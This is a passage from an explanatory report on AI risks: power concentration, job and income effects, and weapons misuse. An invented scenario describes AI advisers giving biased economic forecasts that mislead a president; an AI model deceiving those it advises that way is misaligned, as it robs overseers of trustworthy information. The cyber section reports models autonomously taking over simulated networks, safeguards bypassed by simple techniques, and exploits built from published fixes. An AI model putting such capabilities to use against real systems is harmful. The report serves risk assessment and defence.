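The cost of training keeps most competitors out. Hadshar cites an estimate that Grok 4, the most expensive model known when she wrote in 2025, cost $480 million to train. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 each year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

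But the same paper describes a trend that helps followers. Better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. If computing prices stayed the same, a rival could match a $480 million model a year later for $160 million, and three years later for less than $18 million. A leading developer therefore has to keep spending to stay ahead, and its lead will be short unless it can stop its methods from spreading. Open-weight models add to the pressure because customers can run them without the developer's permission.

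These figures are weak evidence of political power, because the three companies are rivals, their customers can switch, and governments can tax, regulate or break them up. The 88% figure also excludes consumer chatbots and models that businesses run on their own machines. Still, it suggests that a government wanting the best AI has few suppliers, and that those suppliers could lobby together when their interests align.

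A company that could defy a large state would have to be much bigger than any today. Walmart, which has the highest revenue, takes in about $680 billion a year, equal to roughly 0.6% of world output. Hadshar estimates that the world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour. A company that used AI to capture a tenth of that spending would have more than seven times Walmart's revenue, and a government that relied on its taxes would hesitate to oppose it.

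A single company would probably have to turn a short lead into a large one to pull so far ahead. Hadshar thinks this could happen through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Suppose automated research moved ten times as fast as human research. A developer that automated its research six months before its rivals would have made five years' worth of ordinary progress by the time they followed. The rivals would then speed up too, so the leader would have to use those six months to shut them out, for example by winning exclusive government contracts. In the survey Hadshar cites, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

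### Dominance by one country

Hadshar describes a scenario called "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI could grow so much faster than everyone else that it ends up with more than 99% of the world's resources. No country now accounts for more than a quarter of world output. To get from a quarter to 99% in ten years, a country would have to grow by about 82% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%. Reaching half in the same period would take about 15% a year, still well above the roughly 10% that China achieved in its fastest decades.

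Hadshar adds that the country could outgrow the rest of the world by itself only if it already had more than half of world output, gave up gains from trade, and stopped its technology from spreading abroad. It would therefore have to double its share first, which makes reaching 99% of world output within ten years very unlikely.

A government whose country produced half of world output would still have enormous influence. If the country remained a democracy, its own voters could check that government. Barak argues that a world dominated by China would not be free unless China's authoritarian system changed. That is a reason to care which country leads, but people in countries such as Kenya or Peru could not check either the American or the Chinese government.

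*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Restricting access for safety reasons would instead leave the best AI available to fewer parties.

### How the routes combine

Hadshar expects these routes to reinforce one another. Wealth buys political influence, and control of a government brings in more wealth. Both wealth and political power are easier to gain if the public can't work out what is happening. This confusion could come from secrecy, very fast change, AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them, or persuasion aimed at individual politicians. She calls this "epistemic interference" and says it is the least studied part of her account.

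In her invented example, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The government, fearing China, merges the country's AI development into one secret project. Apex gets three of the nine seats on the project's council and supplies its computer systems. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict economic collapse, and the proposal fails. By 2035, the executives of the two companies could take over openly but don't need to.

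Nobody in this story sends in troops or abolishes elections. The story depends heavily on Apex's lead, because less advanced models can't detect the bias in its advice. If a competitor's model had been nearly as good, the president could have used it to check the forecast.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree about how central deliberate power grabs are. Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson to wealth and public understanding. The disagreement matters for policy because audits for secret loyalties could prevent a coup but wouldn't stop a company from buying influence legally.

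### Giving the overseers AI

Barak wants legislatures, courts, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read every document an agency produced, so officials could no longer hide wrongdoing by producing too much paperwork for anyone to read. Its operators could also erase its memory after an inspection, which might let it see far more classified material than any human inspector. In the example of the court that hears 20 appeals a day, AI could screen all 10,000 decisions and pick out the ones that most needed a judge.

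This would help people notice abuses, but it would not give them the power to intervene. A court still needs the legal right to demand the files and a government that obeys its rulings. A monitor built by the same company as the system it inspects might share that system's biases, so oversight bodies would need more than one supplier. Erasing the monitor's memory is also risky if the government decides what the monitor may report, because officials could erase evidence of abuse along with the secrets.

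Even so, the proposal has an advantage over relying on AI to refuse bad orders, because it leaves the decision to act with people who have public authority, and they can start using today's models before anyone attempts a power grab.

### Whether it would last

Dictators die, and foreign enemies or their own people sometimes overthrow them. Hadshar argues that AI could weaken each of these limits on their power. AI systems could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Strikes would achieve nothing if machines did all the work, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies.

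*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power doesn't necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone predicting that outcome has to explain why the means of correction would fail. Hadshar offers an explanation, but most of it assumes nearly complete automation, and part of it assumes a single world power. A regime that still needed human workers or faced strong rivals would be easier to remove.

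Jedlička makes a related criticism of gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He says they include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But that answer is most convincing after people have lost much of their economic leverage. Before then, workers can strike and voters can remove governments, and the threat of losing their jobs gives them a strong reason to do so.

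Their scenario also goes beyond power concentration as defined here. AI systems could come to make the important decisions in institutions, leaving no person or small group in control.

### What could happen within ten years

The gradual erosion of checks on power requires the least advanced AI, and governments could do much of it with existing systems. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would expect moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. That range includes some terrible governments, so the risk could still be serious in countries where the courts are already weak.

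A coup with partly automated forces is plausible within ten years. It would require better AI, but armed forces would also have to hand important functions over to AI, and auditors would have to miss the plot or lack the power to stop it. The last two conditions depend on policy, which governments can still change.

For one company or country to dominate the world, AI would probably have to replace a large share of human work or set off an intelligence explosion that rivals couldn't match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans by 2035, and that such AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. Even then, some progress would have to wait for slow or expensive experiments, and a government would still need time to turn new technology into control over other countries.

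The paper also points out that people and institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, the four years between US presidential elections would bring forty years of change.

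## How AI could widen economic inequality

AI could make incomes much more unequal even if nobody uses it to gain political control. The basic argument is simple and also applies to earlier kinds of automation, but the evidence is harder to interpret because most of it concerns jobs for young workers and very little shows who ends up with the money.

### Three routes to more unequal incomes

Bales describes three ways AI could widen economic inequality. If AI automates tasks that low-paid people do, demand for their work falls and their wages fall with it. If it helps well-paid people do more, employers may pay them even more. AI could also shift income from labour to capital, with less going to wages and more to the owners of companies, computers and software. Because capital ownership is very unequal, this shift would widen the gap in total incomes even if wage differences stayed the same.

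All of this could happen in one office. Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks to check claims and finds that two of them can do the work with an AI system. The other eight have to look for similar jobs elsewhere, which pushes down pay for that kind of work. The senior adjuster who handles the difficult claims can now process far more of them and gets a raise. Most of the money that used to pay the eight clerks goes to the company's shareholders and the AI developer.

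Other effects could offset these losses. Bales notes that higher productivity can increase demand for the tasks that people still do, and that new technology creates new work, as computers created jobs in IT support. But workers may need years to learn the new tasks, and unemployment could rise or wages fall in the meantime. That period could easily last for most of a five- or ten-year window.

AI may not harm the lowest-paid workers most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records to track US jobs since ChatGPT's release, and point out that the occupations most exposed to AI pay more than average. Replacing some programmers could narrow the pay gap between office workers and cleaners. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) cite research in which less experienced workers had some of the largest productivity gains from AI. An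 employer might respond by paying its juniors more or by hiring fewer of them.

The shift of income towards capital depends little on which workers AI replaces. Owners keep the saved salary whether the employee was a clerk or a lawyer, unless competition forces them to lower prices.

### An illustrative economy

In an invented example, a country produces 100 units of output a year, of which 60 go to labour and 40 to capital. The highest-income tenth of the population receives 30% of the labour income and 70% of the capital income, or 18 + 28 = 46 units. AI then cuts labour's share of output from 60% to 40%, while the top tenth's share of each kind of income stays the same.

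| | Before AI | Output unchanged | Output grows 2% a year for ten years | Output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 122 | 200 |
| All wages | 60 | 40 | 49 | 80 |
| Income of the top tenth | 46 | 54 | 66 | 108 |
| Income of the other nine tenths | 54 | 46 | 56 | 92 |
| Top tenth's share | 46% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Inequality rises by the same amount in all three cases after AI, but poverty could move in either direction. If output doubles, the other nine tenths have 70% more income than before, and many poor families are probably better off. But doubling output in ten years would take growth of about 7% a year. At 2% a year, the other nine tenths gain very little as a group, and total wages fall by almost a fifth.

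A family that owns no shares or property lives on wages, so the total income of the other nine tenths may not show how that family fares. Output has to grow by only 17% for that total to return to 54 units, but by 50% for total wages to return to 60. Even then, the average wouldn't show that a clerk who lost a job has no wage.

AI could also weaken workers' bargaining power. Workers can demand higher pay because their employer loses output when they stop work. If a machine could do the job for slightly more than the current wage, a worker may be well paid today but can't demand much of a raise, and the highest wage they can demand falls as the machine gets cheaper. A government payment could replace lost income but wouldn't restore this bargaining power, because people who live on a benefit have no work to withhold.

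### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' August 2026 update. They followed firms that used the payroll company ADP from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in a typical month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment across the groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

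The sample shows no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths while growing by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

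Employers mostly produced this change by hiring fewer young people. They did not dismiss more of them, and the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations. The change is easy to miss because layoff counts don't include people who never get a first job.

The researchers also used records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where it mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists the worker. Young people's employment fell where AI did the task but showed no similar pattern where AI assisted, and there employment grew slightly faster for workers over 40. This fits the idea that AI replaces some workers while making others more valuable.

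But pay has barely changed. Base salaries in the study differed little by age or exposure to AI, and young workers' starting pay had no obvious link to exposure. The data leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. AI's effect on wage inequality is therefore probably still small, though payroll records can't show whether income has shifted from labour to capital.

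### The dispute over causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrank to about 9 points. That could mean something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, has hurt graduates. But AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

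The payroll sample is another reason for caution because it has too many large firms and AI-exposed occupations to represent the whole country. In a large national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data, and the survey result was consistent with no gap.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Firms may be reluctant to train new graduates they rarely meet in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss work by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI and junior hiring weakened considerably after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied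 the same method as closely as their payroll data allowed, and the link persisted. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the different data may explain the disagreement.

Deming dates the start of the decline to before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have started it, but AI could have added to it later. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, and young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations that people can't do from home, which remote work alone can't easily explain.

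Unemployment figures are less alarming than the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to study June, July and August 2026. They chose those months because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer. It did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 was 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range, according to the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim's *Yapay zeka işe alımları vurdu mu?*

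Both sets of results could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a restaurant has left the exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The payroll data suggest that many young people did change occupations, since their employment across all occupations fell by only about 2%. Such moves can still widen inequality if the new jobs pay less or offer little chance of advancement. The household survey is also small, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it too noisy to track narrow groups of young workers, so it could miss a modest effect.

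The Economic Policy Institute, a US research group, argues in *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness because unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. But AI can affect workers without degrees too. In the payroll data, exposed occupations such as clerical work lost young workers even where few employees had been to college. Employ America, another research group, points out that recent graduates had been losing ground to other workers for years before many firms used AI, which is better evidence against AI as the original cause.

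Researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But Johnston and Makridis linked greater exposure to rising employment across whole sectors of the US economy up to 2024 (cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall among young workers, but nobody has established how much.

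### What employers plan to do next

Rost and Stephany's experiment, published in November 2026, gives some idea of what employers might do next. They surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked each to imagine a lasting need for extra staff. Some managers read that the work was standardised and clearly structured, while others read that it required judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee.

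Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing to use AI on a five-point scale. The managers were randomly assigned a description, so the difference must come from the tasks and not from the kind of firm. This suggests that young workers are vulnerable mainly because they do routine work, and that employers could protect some entry-level jobs by redesigning them. But the managers were answering a hypothetical question, and they might choose differently with a real budget.

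Before the experiment, the same managers said they expected AI to reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years, especially juniors. Rost and Stephany, however, had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise. If firms stop training juniors, experienced staff could also become scarce in later years, and the few who remain could earn much more.

In a far more dramatic forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that US unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years, as reported by Jacobs in *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US*. The rate was 4.1% in June 2026, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), so it would have to more than double in under four years. Jacobs also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eventually displace 6 to 7% of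 US workers, probably for a limited time. Nothing in the employment data yet resembles Amodei's forecast, but today's low unemployment doesn't rule it out, because AI systems are still improving quickly and many firms have only begun to use them.

### Inequality between countries

Most advanced AI models come from a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. Bales finds a similar concentration in investment, research, patents and control of the computing power that AI needs. If AI moves income from workers to owners, much of that income could therefore leave the countries where the workers live.

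Suppose a European bank pays a call centre in the Philippines $100 million a year, then replaces it with an American company's AI service for $30 million a year. The bank saves $70 million, and the American company gains $30 million in revenue, some of which it spends on chips and electricity. The Philippines loses $100 million in exports, along with the taxes its government collected on the wages. The world may be richer, since the bank gets the same service for less, but the Filipino workers who lost their jobs can't vote for the European and American governments that could tax the bank and the AI company.

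Bales warns that developing countries could suffer especially badly if AI reduces the value of labour, because many of them depend heavily on demand for their workers. Countries that sell office services are probably the most exposed in the next ten years. Exporters of manufactured goods would be at greater risk if AI also made robots cheap and capable enough to replace low-wage workers. Countries such as South Korea and China began growing richer by selling goods made by cheap labour, and such robots would threaten that route.

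The poorest countries may have less to lose at first, since many of their people farm or trade in person, and a language model can't do much of that work. They could also gain from AI if, for example, a clinic with no specialist got decent medical advice from an open-weight model that costs little to run. But their income gap with rich countries could grow even if both became richer. If income per person rose by 5% a year in rich countries and 3% in poor ones, the ratio of rich to poor incomes would be about 21% larger after ten years.

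There is little direct evidence. Rost and Stephany summarise a 2026 study by Ando and colleagues, who examined online job advertisements in 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, advertisements for occupations more exposed to AI fell relative to others, though not significantly more for junior than for senior jobs. The fall in demand therefore seems to extend well beyond the United States. But job advertisements don't show who received the money employers saved, and they miss much of the informal work in poor countries.

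### When inequality becomes a political danger

A wide income gap is not enough to cause a revolt, since many very unequal countries have remained stable for long periods. Bales describes what else it takes, drawing on the historian of instability Peter Turchin and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rising inequality makes elite positions more valuable, because they offer power and an escape from falling behind. More people compete for them, and those who fail may decide that they will never succeed under the existing system and try to overthrow it. They can find support among the many others alienated by inequality. The result can be years of unrest or an attempted coup, either of which leaves a government less able to handle other problems.

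If this account is right, a shortage of entry-level professional jobs could be more destabilising than its size suggests, because it affects educated young people who expected to join the elite and have the skills to organise. KERA News describes a Georgia Tech engineering graduate who applied for about 450 jobs and had 19 interviews without receiving an offer. In a 2026 ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Graduates' anger could have political consequences even if remote work, rather than AI, turned out to be the cause of the shortage.

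Growth might not remove the danger of unrest either. In the example where output doubles, a graduate could have a higher income than her parents and still see no way into a secure profession. However, graduate unemployment of 7.3% is far from a revolutionary crisis, and the historical account doesn't identify a threshold at which unrest begins. The account is a reason to monitor blocked careers as well as incomes, but it can't be used to estimate how likely unrest is.

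### Whether voters could reverse it

Voters could demand a share of the gains from AI, which is the strongest reason to doubt that extreme inequality would last. Barak makes this argument on Windows on Theory against the fear of a "permanent underclass", a large group whose labour AI has made worthless and who can never move up. He observes that neither main US party has many principled believers in leaving everything to the market, and that dislike of AI is one of the few things their voters agree on.

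Redistribution need not involve enormous sums. If output doubles in the illustrative economy, moving 16 units of income from the top tenth to everyone else would leave both groups with exactly twice their original income. This would require an extra tax of about 15% on the top tenth's income, assuming the tax doesn't discourage investment or drive it abroad. Governments can also make payments quickly, as the United States did with stimulus cheques during the pandemic.

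So the argument depends mainly on whether voters keep enough power to insist on the tax. If the owners who would pay it gain control of the government first, that remedy is no longer available, and inequality has become a problem of concentrated power.

Even in a healthy democracy, redistribution would not repair all of the damage. Bales points out that people depend on work for status and meaning as well as money, and a monthly payment supplies only the money. Redistribution within the United States also would not help a call-centre worker in Manila unless American voters agreed to send some of the money abroad.

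Barak expects governments to make better policies if they prepare them in advance than if they improvise during a backlash. Governments also have a fiscal reason to start early. If output grew by only 2% a year in the illustrative economy, total wages would fall from 60 units to 49 over the decade. A government that relied on taxing wages would then lose revenue just as more people needed its help.

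## How AI could spread dangerous weapons

A handful of attackers could cause a disaster with the right weapon, whereas AI can widen inequality only by changing the incomes of millions of people. Whether AI makes such a disaster more likely depends on what stops would-be attackers today. A chatbot might give them knowledge they lack, but it can't replace a factory for making the weapon.

The Delphi panel's 21% for weapons and cyberattacks covers three kinds of weapon, and the obstacles to using them are very different:

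| Weapon | What an attacker mainly lacks | What AI can supply | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tools | Skill and time | Much of both | Defenders who notice and respond |
| Biological weapons | Knowledge, then materials and laboratory skill | Explanation and advice | Physical work, done in secret |
| Autonomous weapons | Hardware and production | Software for steering and targeting | Factories, parts and money |

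A cyberattack consists mostly of software, so an AI system that can write and test code can do the work itself. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* treats cyberattacks and biological weapons as the near-term dangers, because both depend heavily on software or information, can do great damage and are becoming easier to acquire. It puts autonomous drones in a later, intermediate group. That order fits terrorists better than armies, which already use partly autonomous drones.

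Cyberweapons are the easiest to acquire, but biological weapons would do the most lasting damage. Although a cyberattack could conceivably cost more than $100 billion, organisations can usually rebuild their systems from backups. A biological virus can keep spreading after the attacker has stopped.

### What the simulated attacks measure

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks, because testers can safely let a model attack an imitation network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built one called "The Last Ones", modelled on a company network, with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network, as if it had already broken in, and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

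A long chain of steps is much harder than a single puzzle. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, with no chance to go back, would finish all 32 steps 19% of the time. To finish 60% of the time, it would have to get more than 98% of its steps right.

No model had completed the simulated attack before April 2026. That month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it made available only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed it in six of ten. That version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment, in three of ten attempts.

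AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 also finished, but only once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

| Model | Type | Complete attacks | Average steps reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
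| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 | not stated |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models that finished. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Within a few months, the number of models that finished rose from none to several, which is more informative than the differences between their success rates.

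An attacker doesn't need a high success rate if repeated attempts are cheap. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert someone and make the next one harder.

AISI also tracks the longest cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. That length doubled about every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that pace, it grows about sixfold in a year, for example from 16 minutes to about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend, but AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the two models solved nearly all of them.

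### How a real network differs

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-run company's network because nobody monitors it for intruders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

In December, AISI published results from a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", which has no planted route and has automated protection on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target system in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

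These results also have important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of Windows' main protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. No person or AI system was there to respond to the attack, whereas a company with round-the-clock monitoring would have a fair chance of noticing something in 15 hours.

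*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If the evasion score is a good measure of how well a model avoids detection, the newest models have improved least at the skill they would most need against an alert defender.

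Many organisations don't have an alert defender. Barak points out that hospitals and city halls often can't afford full-time security staff to install updates, let alone monitor their networks day and night. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that Zero Energy doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British business networks on their own.

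### How quickly open-weight models catch up

While a model stays on its developer's computers, the developer can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once anyone can download a model, users can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored on private machines. A dangerous ability therefore spreads much further when an open-weight model has it.

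Researchers measure the delay between closed and open-weight models by finding when the best closed models first reached an open-weight model's score. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. On AISI's short cyber tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the longer simulated attacks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6.

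Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in general capabilities and by longer in cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of cyber abilities and finds that the best open-weight model scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests, and a model that does well on short tasks can still fail at a long attack.

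Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If we add the four-to-seven-month delay that AISI measured, the window for defenders would close between early August and early November. This estimate was always uncertain, because no open-weight model had yet repeated Mythos Preview's jump when AISI measured the delay. AISI also says that its cyber results can't be applied to other abilities, such as biology.

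### Whether the April window has closed

In July, open-weight models still seemed well short of Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine into working attacks. The leading closed models gained full control on an average of 20 of the 41, while the open-weight Kimi K3 did so on none. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep said that GLM-5.2 was good at finding one kind of flaw but that no open-weight model came close to Mythos at exploiting flaws.

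That changed when Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it for Anthropic and concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

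Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. But CAISI, which sells no models, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's broader index gives a less dramatic picture, since six to seven months before August was January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

Open-weight models appear to have reached the April level at building attacks on software flaws within about four months, at the short end of AISI's range, but it isn't clear that they have reached it across cyber skills as a whole. Kimi K3 succeeded only once in The Last Ones, compared with six times for the newer Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3's strength on browser flaws doesn't establish that it can take over a whole network.

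Closed models have also surpassed Mythos Preview. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. If he is right, organisations that have only just prepared for the April level will soon have to prepare for the Zero Energy level.

### The laboratory trial

Testers can't safely run a realistic biological attack, so there is much less evidence about that risk. Hong and colleagues published the most direct experiment in February 2026. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a sequence of practical biology tasks and randomly assigned some of them to have help from AI. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

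If the two groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded with AI and five without it. One more success with AI would have made the groups almost level, so the trial can't show that AI makes novices worse. It was also too small to reliably detect a fairly large benefit. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have required about 320 people in each group.

A secondary analysis pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

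The trial is evidence that a chatbot from mid-2025 could not turn a beginner into a competent virologist, since nearly all participants failed, with or without AI. This fits the view that laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do. It also requires practice and the ability to work out why something has gone wrong.

The trial used models from mid-2025, before the large improvement in cyber abilities, so it doesn't show what later models can do. Models' biological abilities may also have improved since then, though perhaps less quickly, because a model can practise coding on a computer but not handling living cells. A trial with 2026 models would be much more informative, but none seems to have appeared yet.

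We can also learn little from the trial about people who already have training. A beginner lacks both knowledge and practical skill, so better advice may not be enough. An experienced biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge could gain far more from the same advice. There are fewer such people, and very few of them would want to cause mass harm, but they are the ones whose abilities AI is most likely to extend.

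### Autonomous weapons in war

Autonomous weapons have already reached the battlefield, at least in a limited form. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in this mode. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

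In most of these systems, a person still chooses the target. But partial and full autonomy are hard to separate, because a drone that loses its signal and then chooses between two vehicles has made part of the targeting decision.

AI makes drones easier to use, since an army needs fewer skilled pilots and can keep attacking through jamming. The software costs almost nothing to copy, but every drone still needs a motor, a battery and explosives. If half the drones reached their targets and each of those killed one person, an attacker would need 2 million drones to reach the Delphi threshold of 1 million deaths. A large state at war could produce that many, but a small group couldn't.

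A few drones could still kill a political leader or shut an airport, so the spread of these weapons matters even when the harm falls well short of a catastrophe. At the largest scale, though, autonomous weapons mainly add to the power of governments. They are more likely to make a war or a coup worse than to give a lone attacker the means to cause a catastrophe. AI could also affect the stability of nuclear deterrence, even if nobody new acquires a weapon.

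### Why defenders might win in cyberspace

The same model can find a flaw for a criminal or for the company that wrote the software. On Windows on Theory, Barak argues that AI will probably help defenders more in the end. He says software is insecure today because companies earn money from new features, while the cost of a security flaw often falls on someone else. If AI makes coding very cheap, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws.

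AI could also take over tedious security work, such as installing updates and checking settings. A small business could use an AI system to monitor its network all night. Barak hopes AI will eventually make it practical to prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs behave as intended. He accepts that attackers may do better in the short run if they adopt AI before defenders do.

Early access to a new model lets software makers fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them. Suppose a browser has 100 serious flaws and the model can find 90 of them. If the browser's maker fixes all 90, an attacker who gets the model six months later will find very little, because the remaining flaws are the ones it tends to miss. Anthropic gave organisations this kind of early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in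 important software.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the fix reaches them, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser, but not yet delivered to users, to GLM-5.3. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six recent releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could let an attacker read a victim's files as soon as the victim opened a web page.

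Defending Firefox therefore made it easier to attack for a short time. Mozilla could reduce this problem by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Organisations with old equipment that can't be updated have a harder problem, and the NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them offline if they face the internet. It also tells organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days, which would be a big change for many of them.

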